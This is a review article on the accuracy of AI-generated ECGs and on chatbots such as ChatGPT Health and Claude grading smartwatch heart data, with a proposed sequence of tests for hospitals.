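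1. A compression network learns a fixed set of codes that can represent any ECG, much like a vocabulary made of short pieces of signal.
2. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict the next code from the report and the codes so far.
3. Given a new report, the Transformer generates codes one at a time, and a decoder converts them into a waveform.

As with text, predicting the next code doesn't include measuring whether the PR interval or ST segment fits the report.

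In DiffuSETS, the language model only turns the report into a vector. A diffusion model then generates the ECG by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It also receives the patient's sex, age and heart rate. Han and colleagues list an AUC of 0.857 for Auto-TTE and an F1 score of 0.841 for DiffuSETS. Scores like these usually depend on whether a classifier detects the intended diagnosis, so they are poor evidence of whether individual intervals are correct. The two scores also can't be compared.

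The output of the other two systems has to match a real patient. One of them, ECG-LLM, restores missing or poor stretches of ECG with a Llama model whose main layers stay frozen. Selivanov and colleagues gave the same name to a different model, which answers questions. The restoration model's average error when forecasting an ECG was 0.539, but we can't tell from an average which waves it got wrong.

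BCG2ECG, built on a small Qwen model, infers an ECG from a ballistocardiogram, a recording of the tiny body movements that each heartbeat causes. Its data came from only 40 people. According to Han and colleagues, it reproduces the QRS complex more reliably than the P and T waves because the QRS complex is closely tied to the contraction that moves the body. The P and T waves are linked to that movement more weakly and variably. This is the most specific evidence on errors from a model of this kind, and it suggests that the model is much less accurate for parts of the ECG that the input contains little information about.

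Some models can both read and generate signals. *HeartcareGPT* (2025) converts an ECG into codes that a language model can use alongside words, and the same component can repeatedly forecast the next stretch to produce an ECG of any length. *Hypnos* (2026) does something similar for several signals recorded during sleep. Given ten seconds of real data, it generated a continuation in which the height of the ECG's peaks rose and fell with the breathing, as it does in real recordings. The researchers reasonably call such continuations plausible, but they are not records of what the patient's heart did.

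A general-purpose chatbot could in principle write out an ECG as a list of sample values, but apparently no published study has tested how accurate the list would be. The nearest work is *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026), which represents an ECG as a string of symbols that can be converted back into a waveform. The paper tests the notation before any language model has trained on it, so it doesn't show that a model could read or write these strings correctly.

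### Chatbots asked to draw an ECG

Image generators have done badly in the few published attempts. In *Can DALL-E 3 Reliably Generate 12-Lead ECGs and Teaching Illustrations?*, Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 to write a detailed prompt for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, including values for the heart rate, waves and intervals. The picture had P waves and QRS complexes, but it also had the wrong heart rate, several extra waves and no obvious T waves. The researchers compare it to the output of a malfunctioning machine, but also conclude that DALL-E 3 has the potential to draw realistic ECGs.

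GPT-4o also failed at this in *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (2026), a comparison of exam material for medical students. Researchers asked it for a typical ECG of a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, then for ST elevation in eight named leads. Both tracings were clinically wrong. When they asked for a chest X-ray with pneumonia in the right lower lung, the image resembled a chest X-ray but didn't show the pneumonia.

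These few pictures came from models that are now old, and newer image generators may do better. A cardiologist would probably have spotted the errors in the ECGs at once.

### Generating an ECG from a pulse signal

The best measurements of this problem come from models that generate an ECG from a PPG. The two described here are flow models, not language models, so their error rates don't apply to chatbots. But the same difficulty arises for any model that has to generate a patient's waveform from incomplete information, and researchers have compared these two models' outputs with real ECGs recorded at the same time.

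Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PPGFlowECG*, trained their model on recordings from MC-MED, a collection from emergency department visits at Stanford. A shared encoder first learns to compress PPGs and ECGs into similar vectors. The flow model then learns to move from random noise to the compressed ECG along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) × z + t × y

Here z is the noise, y is the compressed ECG, and t runs from 0 to 1. At each point, the network receives xₜ, t and the compressed PPG, and must predict the direction y − z. For a new patient there is no y, so the model starts from fresh noise, follows the predicted direction in ten steps and decodes the result. Different noise produces a different ECG for the same PPG.

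The model preserved heart rate well. On MC-MED, the rate measured from the generated ECG was off by 1.80 beats per minute on average, a small improvement over the 2.16 when measured directly from the PPG. Heart rate is also the one thing a pulse signal already shows clearly.

### Five cardiologists, 100 ECGs

Fang and colleagues also asked five cardiologists to tell real ECGs from generated ones. Each cardiologist judged 100 signals in random order, half of them real. The cases covered six groups of disease, including atrial fibrillation, heart failure and conduction block. Most cardiologists performed at about chance level. One was right 65% of the time, which is probably not luck.

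With 100 signals, a cardiologist's score of 58% would be statistically compatible with guessing, so the test can't rule out that the cardiologists noticed something. But the generated ECGs were realistic enough to fool specialists most of the time.

The cardiologists only had to say which of the 100 signals were real, so the test didn't measure whether the generated ECGs matched the patients. The signals came from 50 cases, apparently with one real ECG and one generated from the same patient's pulse in each. If the cardiologists had diagnosed each signal instead, the researchers could have counted how often a patient's two ECGs led to the same diagnosis.

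A second experiment came closer to this. The same cardiologists looked for atrial fibrillation in 100 segments, half of which had it, and could skip any they could not interpret.

| What the cardiologists had | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPG only | 81% | 68% | 85% |
| PPG and generated ECG | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| PPG and real ECG | 89% | 88% | 93% |

This is the best evidence in favour of generated ECGs. The cardiologists did nearly as well with them as with real ones, and much better than with the PPG alone. Atrial fibrillation is a favourable case, though, because its main sign is the irregular timing of the beats, which the PPG also records. The generated ECG may have helped mostly by presenting that timing in a form cardiologists are used to reading.

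For a single reader, accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, but the average accuracy with the generated ECG is oddly below both. This can happen if the five cardiologists skipped different segments, so the skipped segments must have affected the results.

### Good timing, poor intervals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PPG2ECG*, tried to make generated ECGs match the body more closely. They wrote equations for an idealised heartbeat in which each electrical wave comes at a set point in the cycle and the pulse arrives after a delay. During training, they penalised their flow model for ECGs that strayed too far from these equations. The penalty raised the F1 score for placing heartbeats within 50 ms of the correct position from 0.62 to 0.74.

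The researchers then used software to measure the intervals in the generated and real ECGs, and ran PPGFlowECG on the same recordings.

| Average error on MC-MED | PPGFlowECG | PPG2ECG | Usual limit in adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR interval | 68.9 ms | 59.9 ms | 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS duration | 48.1 ms | 38.6 ms | Wide from 120 ms |
| QT interval | 32.5 ms | 29.3 ms | Depends on heart rate |
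| Corrected QT interval | 35.9 ms | 32.2 ms | About 440 ms |
| P wave duration | 28.8 ms | 19.3 ms | |
| T wave duration | 37.7 ms | 21.3 ms | |

PPG2ECG did better on every row, but its errors are still too large for most medical uses. Its PR intervals were off by about 60 ms on average, whereas guessing 160 ms for a patient with a normal PR interval would be off by at most 40 ms. With a QRS error of 39 ms, a normal duration of 90 ms could come out as 129 ms, which a doctor would read as a conduction problem. Some of the error must come from the measuring software, which can misplace the start of a P wave in either the real or the generated ECG. Patients with abnormal intervals also contribute to the average.

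Neither model's ST error is in a unit doctors can use. Wang and colleagues rescaled each ten-second ECG to the same average and spread, which removes the millivolt scale. PPG2ECG's average ST error of 0.14 on this scale can't be converted to millimetres unless we know how much each patient's ECG was rescaled. Both models also generate only one of the twelve leads, so their output would not show a heart attack that appears only in the other eleven.

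PPG2ECG's average heart rate error was 3.94 beats per minute on MC-MED and between 3.47 and 10.49 on three other collections. On the same three collections, Wang and colleagues measured errors of 6.54 to 13.30 for PPGFlowECG, much higher than the 2.30 to 3.23 that Fang and colleagues reported for their own model. The main reason is probably that Fang and colleagues trained the model on part of each collection, while Wang and colleagues used the released model without retraining. The two studies also used different software to find the heartbeats. The test without retraining is more relevant to someone who wants to use such a model on new patients with a new device.

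### Detecting disease from a generated ECG

Both teams ran their generated ECGs through a classifier for six groups of heart and blood vessel disease. They compared the results with those of PaPaGei, a model that works directly on the PPG.

| AUC on MC-MED | PPGFlowECG study | PPG2ECG study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated ECG, average of six groups | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| PaPaGei on the PPG, average of six groups | 0.572 | 0.543 |
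| Generated ECG, atrial fibrillation and flutter | 0.708 | 0.697 |
| Generated ECG, heart failure | 0.604 | 0.551 |

An average AUC of 0.63 is modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both models did best on atrial fibrillation and flutter, where timing matters most. The labels make the task harder because they are billing codes for the whole visit, including conditions such as aortic aneurysm that may not affect the ECG. Neither team's main comparison includes the score for real ECGs, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from generating the ECGs.

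It may seem that generating an ECG recovers information that the pulse signal lacks, and Wang and colleagues suggest something like this. It can't be true in a strict sense. The generated ECG depends only on the PPG, random noise and what the model learned from other patients, so it can't hold more information about this patient than the PPG does. Belhasin, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware PPG-2-ECG for Enhanced Cardiovascular Diagnosis using Diffusion Models*, express this as an inequality:

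I(Y; C) ≥ I(X̂; C)

Y is the PPG, X̂ is the generated ECG, C is the patient's condition, and I is the amount of information one variable carries about another. The generated ECG can still be useful, because it may present the information in a form that an existing classifier or a cardiologist can use. But a sufficiently good classifier working on the PPG would do at least as well, so the advantage over PaPaGei may not extend to other PPG models.

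### The same pulse with and without ST depression

Many different ECGs can go with the same pulse signal (PPG). To see how this affects a generated ECG, suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 patients have identical PPGs. In 50 of them (5%), the ST segment is 2 mm too low, a possible sign that the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. In the other 950, it is level.

One common way to train a model is to minimise the squared error. If the model draws an ST depression of a mm, its average squared error is:

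0.05 × (a − 2)² + 0.95 × a²

This is smallest at a = 0.1. Because all the patients have the same pulse, the model shows a depression of 0.1 mm for everyone. That is a tenth of a small square on ECG paper, which a doctor would read as normal.

A flow or diffusion model instead learns to produce each possible ECG as often as it really occurs. A perfect model would generate a 2 mm ST depression in 5% of its outputs and a level ST segment in the rest. But random noise, rather than the patient's heart, would determine which outputs show the depression.

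| | Least-squares model | Perfect random sampler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ST depression shown | 0.1 mm for everyone | 2 mm for about 50 patients, none for the others |
| Average squared error | 0.19 mm² | 0.38 mm² |
| Patients with the depression found (of 50) | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| False alarms (of 950) | 0 | 47 or 48 |

The sampler flags 5% of the patients with the depression and 5% of those without it, so its alarms carry no information. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, since the sampler is already perfect at the task it was trained for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that even a perfect flow would draw from the range of plausible ECGs for a pulse rather than recover the patient's own.

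Real pulse signals differ, and a PPG may correlate weakly with heart disease. If so, the share of patients with ST depression would vary with the pulse signal, and both models would do somewhat better than in the example. They would still fail in the same way whenever the pulse signal isn't enough to tell whether a patient has ST depression.

### Why the usual measures miss this

Average waveform error gives every sample the same weight, whatever its medical importance. At 75 beats per minute, a beat lasts 800 ms and its ST segment about 100 ms. If a model completely misses a 2 mm ST depression, an eighth of the samples are wrong by 2 mm, so the average error is 0.25 mm. Shifting the whole trace up by 0.3 mm would produce a larger average error, even though a doctor would ignore the shift. *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* likewise warns that measures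 of overall reconstruction can hide errors in short but informative waves.

Wang and colleagues scaled each ECG to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a flat line at 0 has a root mean square error of exactly 1.00. PPG2ECG's published error was 1.07, slightly worse than the flat line's, even though its ECGs are obviously more useful. The measure is at fault because a QRS complex drawn slightly too early adds error twice, once where the peak is drawn and again where it should have been.

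Squared error also favours blurred signals. When Belhasin and colleagues averaged 100 generated ECGs for each pulse, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.22, but the results were much less like real ECGs. The Fréchet distance, which measures how much a collection of generated signals differs from a collection of real ones, rose from 0.32 to 11.5. Averaging may also explain why PPG2ECG had a lower error with 5 steps (1.02) than with 20 (1.10). A single step would produce the average of the possible ECGs, and with only a few steps the output probably stays closer to that average.

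The Fréchet distance has the opposite weakness. It compares collections of ECGs, regardless of which ECG belongs to which patient. In the ST example, the random sampler would get a perfect score because exactly the right share of its outputs show the depression. Expert ratings of realism have the same weakness. A cardiologist has no reason to call a level ST segment fake, since most real ones are level.

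Correlation compares each output with the patient's own ECG, but large waves dominate it. For a simplified beat with a QRS complex 1 mV high and a T wave of 0.3 mV, the correlation between versions with and without ST depression is still about 0.95. A small delay can sharply lower the correlation even if every wave has the right shape. PPG2ECG's average correlation with the real ECGs was only 0.19, and PPGFlowECG's was 0.005 in the same test. These figures mainly reflect slightly mistimed beats, so they don't measure how often a model missed a disease.

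The average is still useful for judging published examples. Wang and colleagues show three ECGs generated by PPG2ECG, with correlations of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93, but the model's average correlation is 0.19. A reader who saw only those three would think the model was far better than it is.

### Comparisons that reveal the failure

The most direct check is to record a real ECG at the same time and count findings patient by patient. For each finding, such as a long PR interval, researchers would report how many patients had it in both the real and generated ECGs, how many had it only in the real one, and how many had it only in the generated one. In the ST example, this count reveals the errors of both models. Wang and colleagues had the paired measurements to do this but reported only average errors, which can't show whether the generated ECGs preserved the abnormal intervals. For restoration,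 researchers can delete a stretch of a good recording, let the model fill it in and compare the result with the original. The deleted stretches should include rare events such as premature beats, because a model can fill in ordinary beats by copying the ones nearby.

Another check is to compare the generated ECG with a different patient's real ECG, a version of the mismatched-input test that Oh and colleagues used on ECG models. The other patient should have a similar heart rate so that timing doesn't decide the result. If the generated ECG fits the wrong patient as well as the right one, it isn't specific to either. In the example, the sampler's output matches the patient's own ECG on whether ST depression is present 90.5% of the time, and it matches any other patient's ECG just as often. Always drawing a level ST segment would be right more often, 95% of the time.

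A third check needs no real ECG, so a hospital could also use it on new patients. It consists of running a flow or diffusion model many times on the same pulse. Because the model starts from random noise, its outputs can differ. In the model, the pulse determines the features that stay the same in every output, such as the heart rate. If the ST segment varies from run to run, the pulse does not determine it. Consistent outputs can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake, and a least-squares model gives the same 0.1 mm every time.

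Belhasin and colleagues build on this idea by generating 100 ECGs for each pulse, scoring each one with a classifier and averaging the scores. They prove that the average is the correct probability of disease if both the generator and the classifier are perfect. In the ST example, every patient would get a probability of 5%, which doesn't identify the 50 with ST depression but does show the uncertainty. A doctor who sees that probability knows that only a real ECG can settle the question, while a single generated ECG with a level ST segment could lead the doctor to think that someone has already checked for ST depression.

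In their experiments on 11 conditions, averaging the scores worked better than classifying one generated ECG or an average of many generated ECGs. The evidence is partly circular, because the ECG collection with disease labels had no PPGs and the researchers had to generate the PPGs too. Their real PPGs came from hospital equipment, as did those in MC-MED. A smartwatch on a moving wrist records a noisier pulse, which would leave even more of the ECG undetermined.

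## Heart-health grades from smartwatch data: ChatGPT Health

People who ask a chatbot about their smartwatch data usually give it numbers the watch has already calculated, such as a resting heart rate, rather than the pulse signal itself. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a product that can use such data (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). It began with a waiting list and could connect to Apple Health, the app that stores an Apple Watch's data. A few days later, Anthropic gave Claude a similar connection.

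Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tried both that month. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. After ten years of wearing the watch, he had 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements in the app. Before he asked for grades, ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity.

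| Chatbot | Data | Request | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Apple Health | Simple scores for heart health and longevity | F |
| ChatGPT | Apple Health and medical records | A score for cardiovascular health over the decade | D |
| ChatGPT | Same | Same question, repeated | F to B |
| Claude | Apple Health | A grade for cardiac health | C |
| Claude | Same | Same question, repeated | C to B− |

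When Fowler challenged the F, ChatGPT called it a "blunt, heuristic readout" of the watch data and offered a more useful score, so he connected his medical records.

Fowler's own doctor rejected the F, saying Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis "baseless" and said the product wasn't ready to give any medical advice.

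### Numbers instead of waveforms

A smartwatch's software calculates heart rate from the PPG, then combines it with other data to estimate fitness. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) lists movement, sleep and activity patterns among the data ChatGPT can read. Fowler's grades were therefore based mostly on derived values and, in the later attempts, also on his medical records.

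A chatbot that receives "58 beats per minute" as text doesn't have to find a QRS complex in a picture, which removes one source of error. But the watch may already have made a mistake, so the chatbot can quote the number correctly and still be wrong about the patient. The stored number gives no sign of the mistake. A doctor who doubts a PR interval can look at the ECG again, but a fitness estimate from 2019 usually has no trace behind it to check.

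Giving a model the raw signal has its own problems. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), GPT-4o mini returned a heart rate for all 1,003 optical recordings, while ordinary software withheld an answer for about 30% of them because the signal failed its quality checks. GPT-4o mini was off by 12 beats per minute on average. The software was a weak baseline, with an average error of 22 beats per minute even on the recordings it accepted.

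### An estimate of fitness treated as a measurement

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of the bad grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a mask and a treadmill or exercise bike. An Apple Watch estimates it from how the heart rate responds to outdoor walks, runs and hikes, along with the wearer's age, sex, height and weight.

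Several studies have compared such estimates with a mask test. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (2024) used the Apple Watch Series 7. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025) used several models, mostly the Series 9 and Ultra 2. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested that newer model, and *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026) tested Google's Pixel Watch 3.

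| Watch | People | Average difference from the mask test (mL/kg/min) | Average size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Watch Series 7 | 19 | −4.5 | 15.8% |
| Apple Watch, several models | 28 | −6.1 | 13.3% |
| Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 | −6.3 | 13.2% |
| Pixel Watch 3 | 26 | −0.5 | 8.7% |

Fowler writes that the estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. That figure matches the 13.3% in the 2025 study, but the study's figure is the average size of the errors in either direction.

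The error varies too much between people to be corrected by adding 13% to every estimate. In the Series 10 study, about 95% of the watch's estimates should fall between 18 mL/kg/min too low and 6 too high. If the watch shows 35, the true value could be from about 29 to 53. For a man in his forties, that range runs from below average to excellent. The watch put only 5 of the 35 participants in the correct fitness band, and it was off by two or more bands for 18 of them.

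Most of those participants were young and very fit. The estimates were too low by an average of 7.8 mL/kg/min for the fitter participants but only 2.4 for the other ten. The watch might therefore have been roughly right about Fowler, but nobody seems to have measured his VO2 max.

It was reasonable for ChatGPT to consider fitness, since VO2 max is a strong predictor of early death and Fowler had asked about longevity. But ChatGPT gave a rough estimate of it too much weight when it also had blood pressure and cholesterol results. Claude did something similar, grading his VO2 max a D+ without enough caution about the number's source.

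ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive heartbeats. *The Validity of Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2* (2024) cites evidence that HRV helps predict outcomes after a heart attack. But Davis-Wilson, Hegarty-Craver and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch*, point out that gaps in the data, from a poor signal or not wearing the watch enough, can degrade health measures such as HRV. Topol said HRV shouldn't be the "main driver" of a heart assessment.

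### A new watch can look like a change in the body

When Fowler asked ChatGPT to chart his heart rate over the decade, the chart showed big jumps in his resting rate whenever he got a new Apple Watch. The watches probably measured differently, but ChatGPT treated the jumps as information about his health. Apple told him that it keeps improving these measurements. Those improvements make new readings more accurate but harder to compare with old ones.

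ChatGPT's first warning to Fowler was about a rise in his resting heart rate. He doesn't say whether the rise coincided with a new watch, which could cause such a warning.

Calculating the trend with software doesn't solve this. Suppose a person's resting heart rate stays the same for ten years, but a new watch halfway through reads 3 beats per minute higher. For a step of height h in the middle of a period of length T, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is:

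slope = 1.5 × h / T = 1.5 × 3 / 10 = 0.45 beats per minute per year

The line rises by 4.5 beats per minute over ten years, more than the step itself. With thousands of readings, the trend would be highly statistically significant even though none of it would reflect a change in the heart.

Software updates can have the same effect without a new watch. *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research* (2020) warns that updates may alter the private formulas that turn the optical signal into a heart rate. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (2025) found that changing the software version could substantially distort comparisons of activity over time, in either direction. Apple introduced its VO2 max estimate in 2017 and changed the method in 2021. Fowler therefore can't have had ten years of these estimates,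 and a long series of them may mix two methods.

Changing brands could matter even more. Based on the averages in the table above, someone who switched from an Apple Watch Series 10 to a Pixel Watch 3 might appear to gain nearly 6 mL/kg/min. According to the Series 10 study, each real gain of 3.5 mL/kg/min is associated with an 11% lower risk of death. The studies tested different people, so the true gap between the two watches may be smaller or larger.

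A safer analysis would compare each reading only with earlier readings from the same watch. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system that does this by calculating a person's usual range from the last 28 valid days on one device and starting again when the device changes. However, this approach can miss a real change that happens around the time of the switch. Wearing both watches for a couple of weeks would help to distinguish a real change from a difference between the watches.

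### Forgotten details and unstable grades

ChatGPT did not retain Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs across conversations. It had his recent blood tests but sometimes left them out of its analysis.

A chatbot can use only the information its software puts into the current conversation, and a ten-year record is far too long to include in full. A VO2 max is hard to interpret without the person's age and sex, because a value of 35 is poor for a man of 25 but well above average for a man of 65.

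There is also no agreed formula for turning this mixture of data into a letter grade, so the chatbot has to set the weights itself and may set them differently each time. As an invented example, suppose a person's blood pressure and cholesterol deserve an A (4 points), while VO2 max and HRV deserve an F (0 points).

| Weight on VO2 max and HRV | Average points | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.0 | B |
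| 50% | 2.0 | C |
| 75% | 1.0 | D |
| 90% | 0.4 | F |

Changing the weights alone could produce the whole range of grades that Fowler saw. This fits OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT may weigh the connected sources "slightly differently" from one conversation to the next, but a swing from F to B seems too large for a slight difference in weighting.

### What the companies said

OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wild swings and was working to make the answers more stable before opening the product to everyone. Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs naturally vary, that it has no separate version of Claude for health and that Claude can give only general context. Apple said it hadn't worked directly with either company on these products.

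OpenAI's failure to reproduce the swings is hard to interpret because the company doesn't say what data it used or how many times it asked, and Fowler doesn't say how many times he repeated the question. Both accounts could be true if the swings depended on something unusual in his records. The Post discloses that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

Both companies also say their products don't diagnose. Fowler hadn't asked for a diagnosis, and an F for heart health doesn't name a disease, but many people would take it as a sign that something is seriously wrong. The chatbots could have declined to give a grade, as they did when he asked at what age he might die.

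### How much one journalist's test can show

The swing from F to B is the strongest result because it doesn't depend on the doctors being right. Ten years of data barely change between questions, so at most one of those grades can be correct. A person who asked only once could not have known how unstable the grade was.

The evidence that the F itself was wrong is good but less direct. Fowler's doctor judged his risk of a heart attack, whereas the chatbot graded a vaguer mixture of heart health, fitness and longevity. The doctor did order another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor that neither chatbot had mentioned. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reasonably asks whether the doctor ordered it mainly out of caution.

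One person's data can't show how often such grades are wrong, or whether Claude is generally steadier than ChatGPT. Fowler also asked for a single letter grade, which probably made both products perform worse. He liked ChatGPT's charts and its answers to narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

MedCity News reports Fowler's experience alongside that of Amy Gleason, a US health official. Her daughter, who has a rare disease, gave ChatGPT Health her medical records after a clinical trial rejected her. ChatGPT suggested that the trial had excluded her for a bowel condition she might not have. This is also a single case, and MedCity News doesn't say whether her doctors agreed. It involved written records, not wearable data, so it doesn't contradict Fowler's findings.

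### Later versions and larger studies

OpenAI opened the product to adults across the US on July 23, 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). With permission, ChatGPT can now use health data in any conversation, and users can correct their lists of conditions and medications. That may reduce errors from missing or outdated information. Paying users got a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored better than GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks. The announcement gives no figures for how consistent ChatGPT's answers are when a question is repeated or how accurate they are on watch data, and it warns that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes". The product reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026).

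No published study seems to have repeated Fowler's test on many people, but several have examined parts of the problem. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 4,084 ten-option questions about the daily values of 200 real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 72.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 60.2% and GPT-5.4 51.2%. The models did use the data. Without the wearable values, Claude's accuracy fell to 17.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

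GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% on interpreting health patterns and 45.0% on calculating from the numbers. Its calculation score rose to 72.9% when it could run Python code. It also relied on prior knowledge. When asked how strongly two signals were related, it was right 63% of the time for obvious pairs, such as steps and calories burned, but only 15% of the time for equally strong links that it had to find in the person's data.

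However, *WearableQA* can't detect the main problem in Fowler's case, because it calculates the correct answers from the same readings the models receive. A model that relies on an inaccurate VO2 max estimate would lose no points for doing so.

Kodathala and colleagues used data for ten invented people whose true values they knew. The researchers were testing their own company's product, but they also report how models did when given only a plain 45-day export. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 96% of the 100 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98%, so the newest models handle simple totals and averages well.

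Trends were much harder, with only 44% of answers about a four-week HRV trend correct across nine models. Based on the published scores, at least 36 of the roughly 50 wrong answers concerned people whose HRV had no real trend. The test probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because its definition of a trend matches the rule in the company's product. One of the invented people switched watch brands, which hardly affected accuracy. But the study doesn't mention any shift in that person's readings, so it probably didn't recreate the jumps that Fowler found.

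The same study tested six open models on 20 sleep questions, with each question repeated five times. All five answers matched only 49% of the time. This test didn't include the three newest commercial models, so it's unclear whether current versions of ChatGPT and Claude would give Fowler a more consistent grade.

In a Google study, *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (2026), Heydari, Gu and colleagues tested whether models planning an analysis of wearable data check that there is enough usable data to answer the question. An ordinary Gemini 2 model scored 5.3% on this, while a version with a dedicated data analysis step scored 66.5%. Clinicians also reviewed health summaries that another part of the system wrote from wearable data, blood tests and other information. They rated 15% of the summaries as potentially causing mild harm and 2% as potentially causing moderate to severe harm.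 Gemini 2 is now old, and newer models may do better.

These ratings concern possible harm. Published reports through early December 2026 don't appear to include a documented case of a patient injured by a chatbot's reading of smartwatch data. The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* classes Fowler's test as an AI incident, but it names no injured person, and its AI-generated explanation describes only potential harm. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because the harm Topol worried about would be hard to trace. If someone with heart disease got a B and put off seeing a doctor, probably nobody would connect the delay to the chatbot.

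## Tests on stored recordings before clinical use

Researchers found most of the failures in the previous sections by removing the recording, replacing it, repeating the question or measuring the trace themselves. A hospital can do the same with recordings from its own archive before a model's answers reach any patient. It should test the exact model version, prompt and software it plans to use. If the supplier updates the model or the hospital rewrites the prompt, the old results may no longer apply, so someone has to repeat the tests.

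The unofficial sequence below starts with the tests that take the least work. If a model writes a report even when it is given no ECG, there is little point in collecting hundreds of heart attack recordings to test it further.

| Test | Procedure | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input checks | Ordinary software checks the file, leads, scale and signal quality before the model runs | Lost uploads, mislabelled leads, wrong scale, unusable signal | A good recording that the model misreads |
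| Withheld, blank and mismatched recordings | Send the same request with no recording, a flat line, noise and another patient's recording | Invented reports, and answers taken from the accompanying text | A model that gets only a general impression from the recording |
| Known changes to the signal | Alter the rate, amplitude or leads and compare the answers before and after | Measurements that don't follow the signal | Errors on diseases that are hard to imitate |
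| Comparison with measurement software | Check the reported numbers against each other and against separate measurements | Contradictory or invented numbers | Errors the software shares, and findings it can't measure |
| Repeated queries | Send each recording several times in new sessions, with the same and different wording | Unstable answers | The same mistake every time |
| Calibration and declining | Compare confidence with outcomes, and count declined cases | Overconfidence, and too many or too few refusals | Patient groups in which confidence is less reliable |
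| Errors by group on local data | Count misses and false alarms by diagnosis, device and patient group | Weaknesses hidden by the average | Problems in groups with few cases |

### Checking the recording before the model reads it

Ordinary software first checks that a readable file of the right length has arrived and that it belongs to the right patient.

If the hospital stores the recorded samples, software can also check the limb leads with simple arithmetic. Each of these leads is the difference in voltage between two limbs:

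I = left arm − right arm

II = left leg − right arm

III = left leg − left arm

Lead II therefore equals lead I plus lead III at every moment. If someone has swapped the labels of leads I and II in the file, the equation fails. But it still holds if a nurse swapped the two arm electrodes, because the machine did the same arithmetic with the wrong voltages. An upside-down lead I is a useful warning of that mistake. The equation can't reveal swapped chest leads either.

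The scale needs its own check, because the gain can differ as well as the paper speed. *Association of Epicardial Adipose Tissue Thickness With Heart Rate Variability* used ECGs recorded at double the usual gain and paper speed. The label on the page can be misleading too. According to MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-25 Update Guide (2005 to 2011 edition)*, notes from tests of real equipment, the 2011 edition of the main ECG standard dropped the test that 1 mV produces 10 mm on the record. On an ECG marked "10 mm/mV", 1 mV may therefore measure 7 mm on a small screen or 13 mm on paper. The grid usually shrinks or grows with the trace, so counting squares still gives the right voltage, but measuring in real millimetres can give the wrong one. Software should reject pictures that show neither the grid nor the calibration pulse.

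Even dedicated software can fail on a poor signal. *CardioFusion-AI* (Krishnan and Janakiraman, 2026) tested a program that finds heartbeats on fetal ECGs. Its F1 score was 0.89 to 0.98 on recordings taken directly from the fetus, but only 0.19 to 0.34 on the much noisier signals from the mother's abdomen. The program did better on recordings that more often passed an automatic quality check (correlation 0.93), so such a check can help predict which results to trust.

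The check was much better at detecting a missing heart signal than at grading a noisy one. In simulated ECGs, its quality score was 0.988 for clean signals and 0.946 with severe noise, but 0.19 when there was no heart signal. Even so, 27% of the eight-second recordings without a heartbeat passed the part of the check that tests whether the heart rate and rhythm are plausible.

Krishnan and Janakiraman also trained several networks to estimate heart rate. These weren't language models, but one that used only the ECG behaved much like a model with the mirage effect. When the ECG was missing, its average error was 14.3 beats per minute. The true rates were spread evenly from 50 to 110, so always answering "80" would have given an average error of about 15. Without a signal, the network was therefore about as accurate as a guess at a typical heart rate, and a doctor would have no reason to find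 such an answer suspicious.

Networks that used both ECG and PPG handled a missing signal better. When the PPG was missing, the error was 5.77 beats per minute for a network that always weighted the two signals equally, and 1.56 for one that also received the quality scores. But the second network barely adjusted its weights when a signal was noisy rather than missing.

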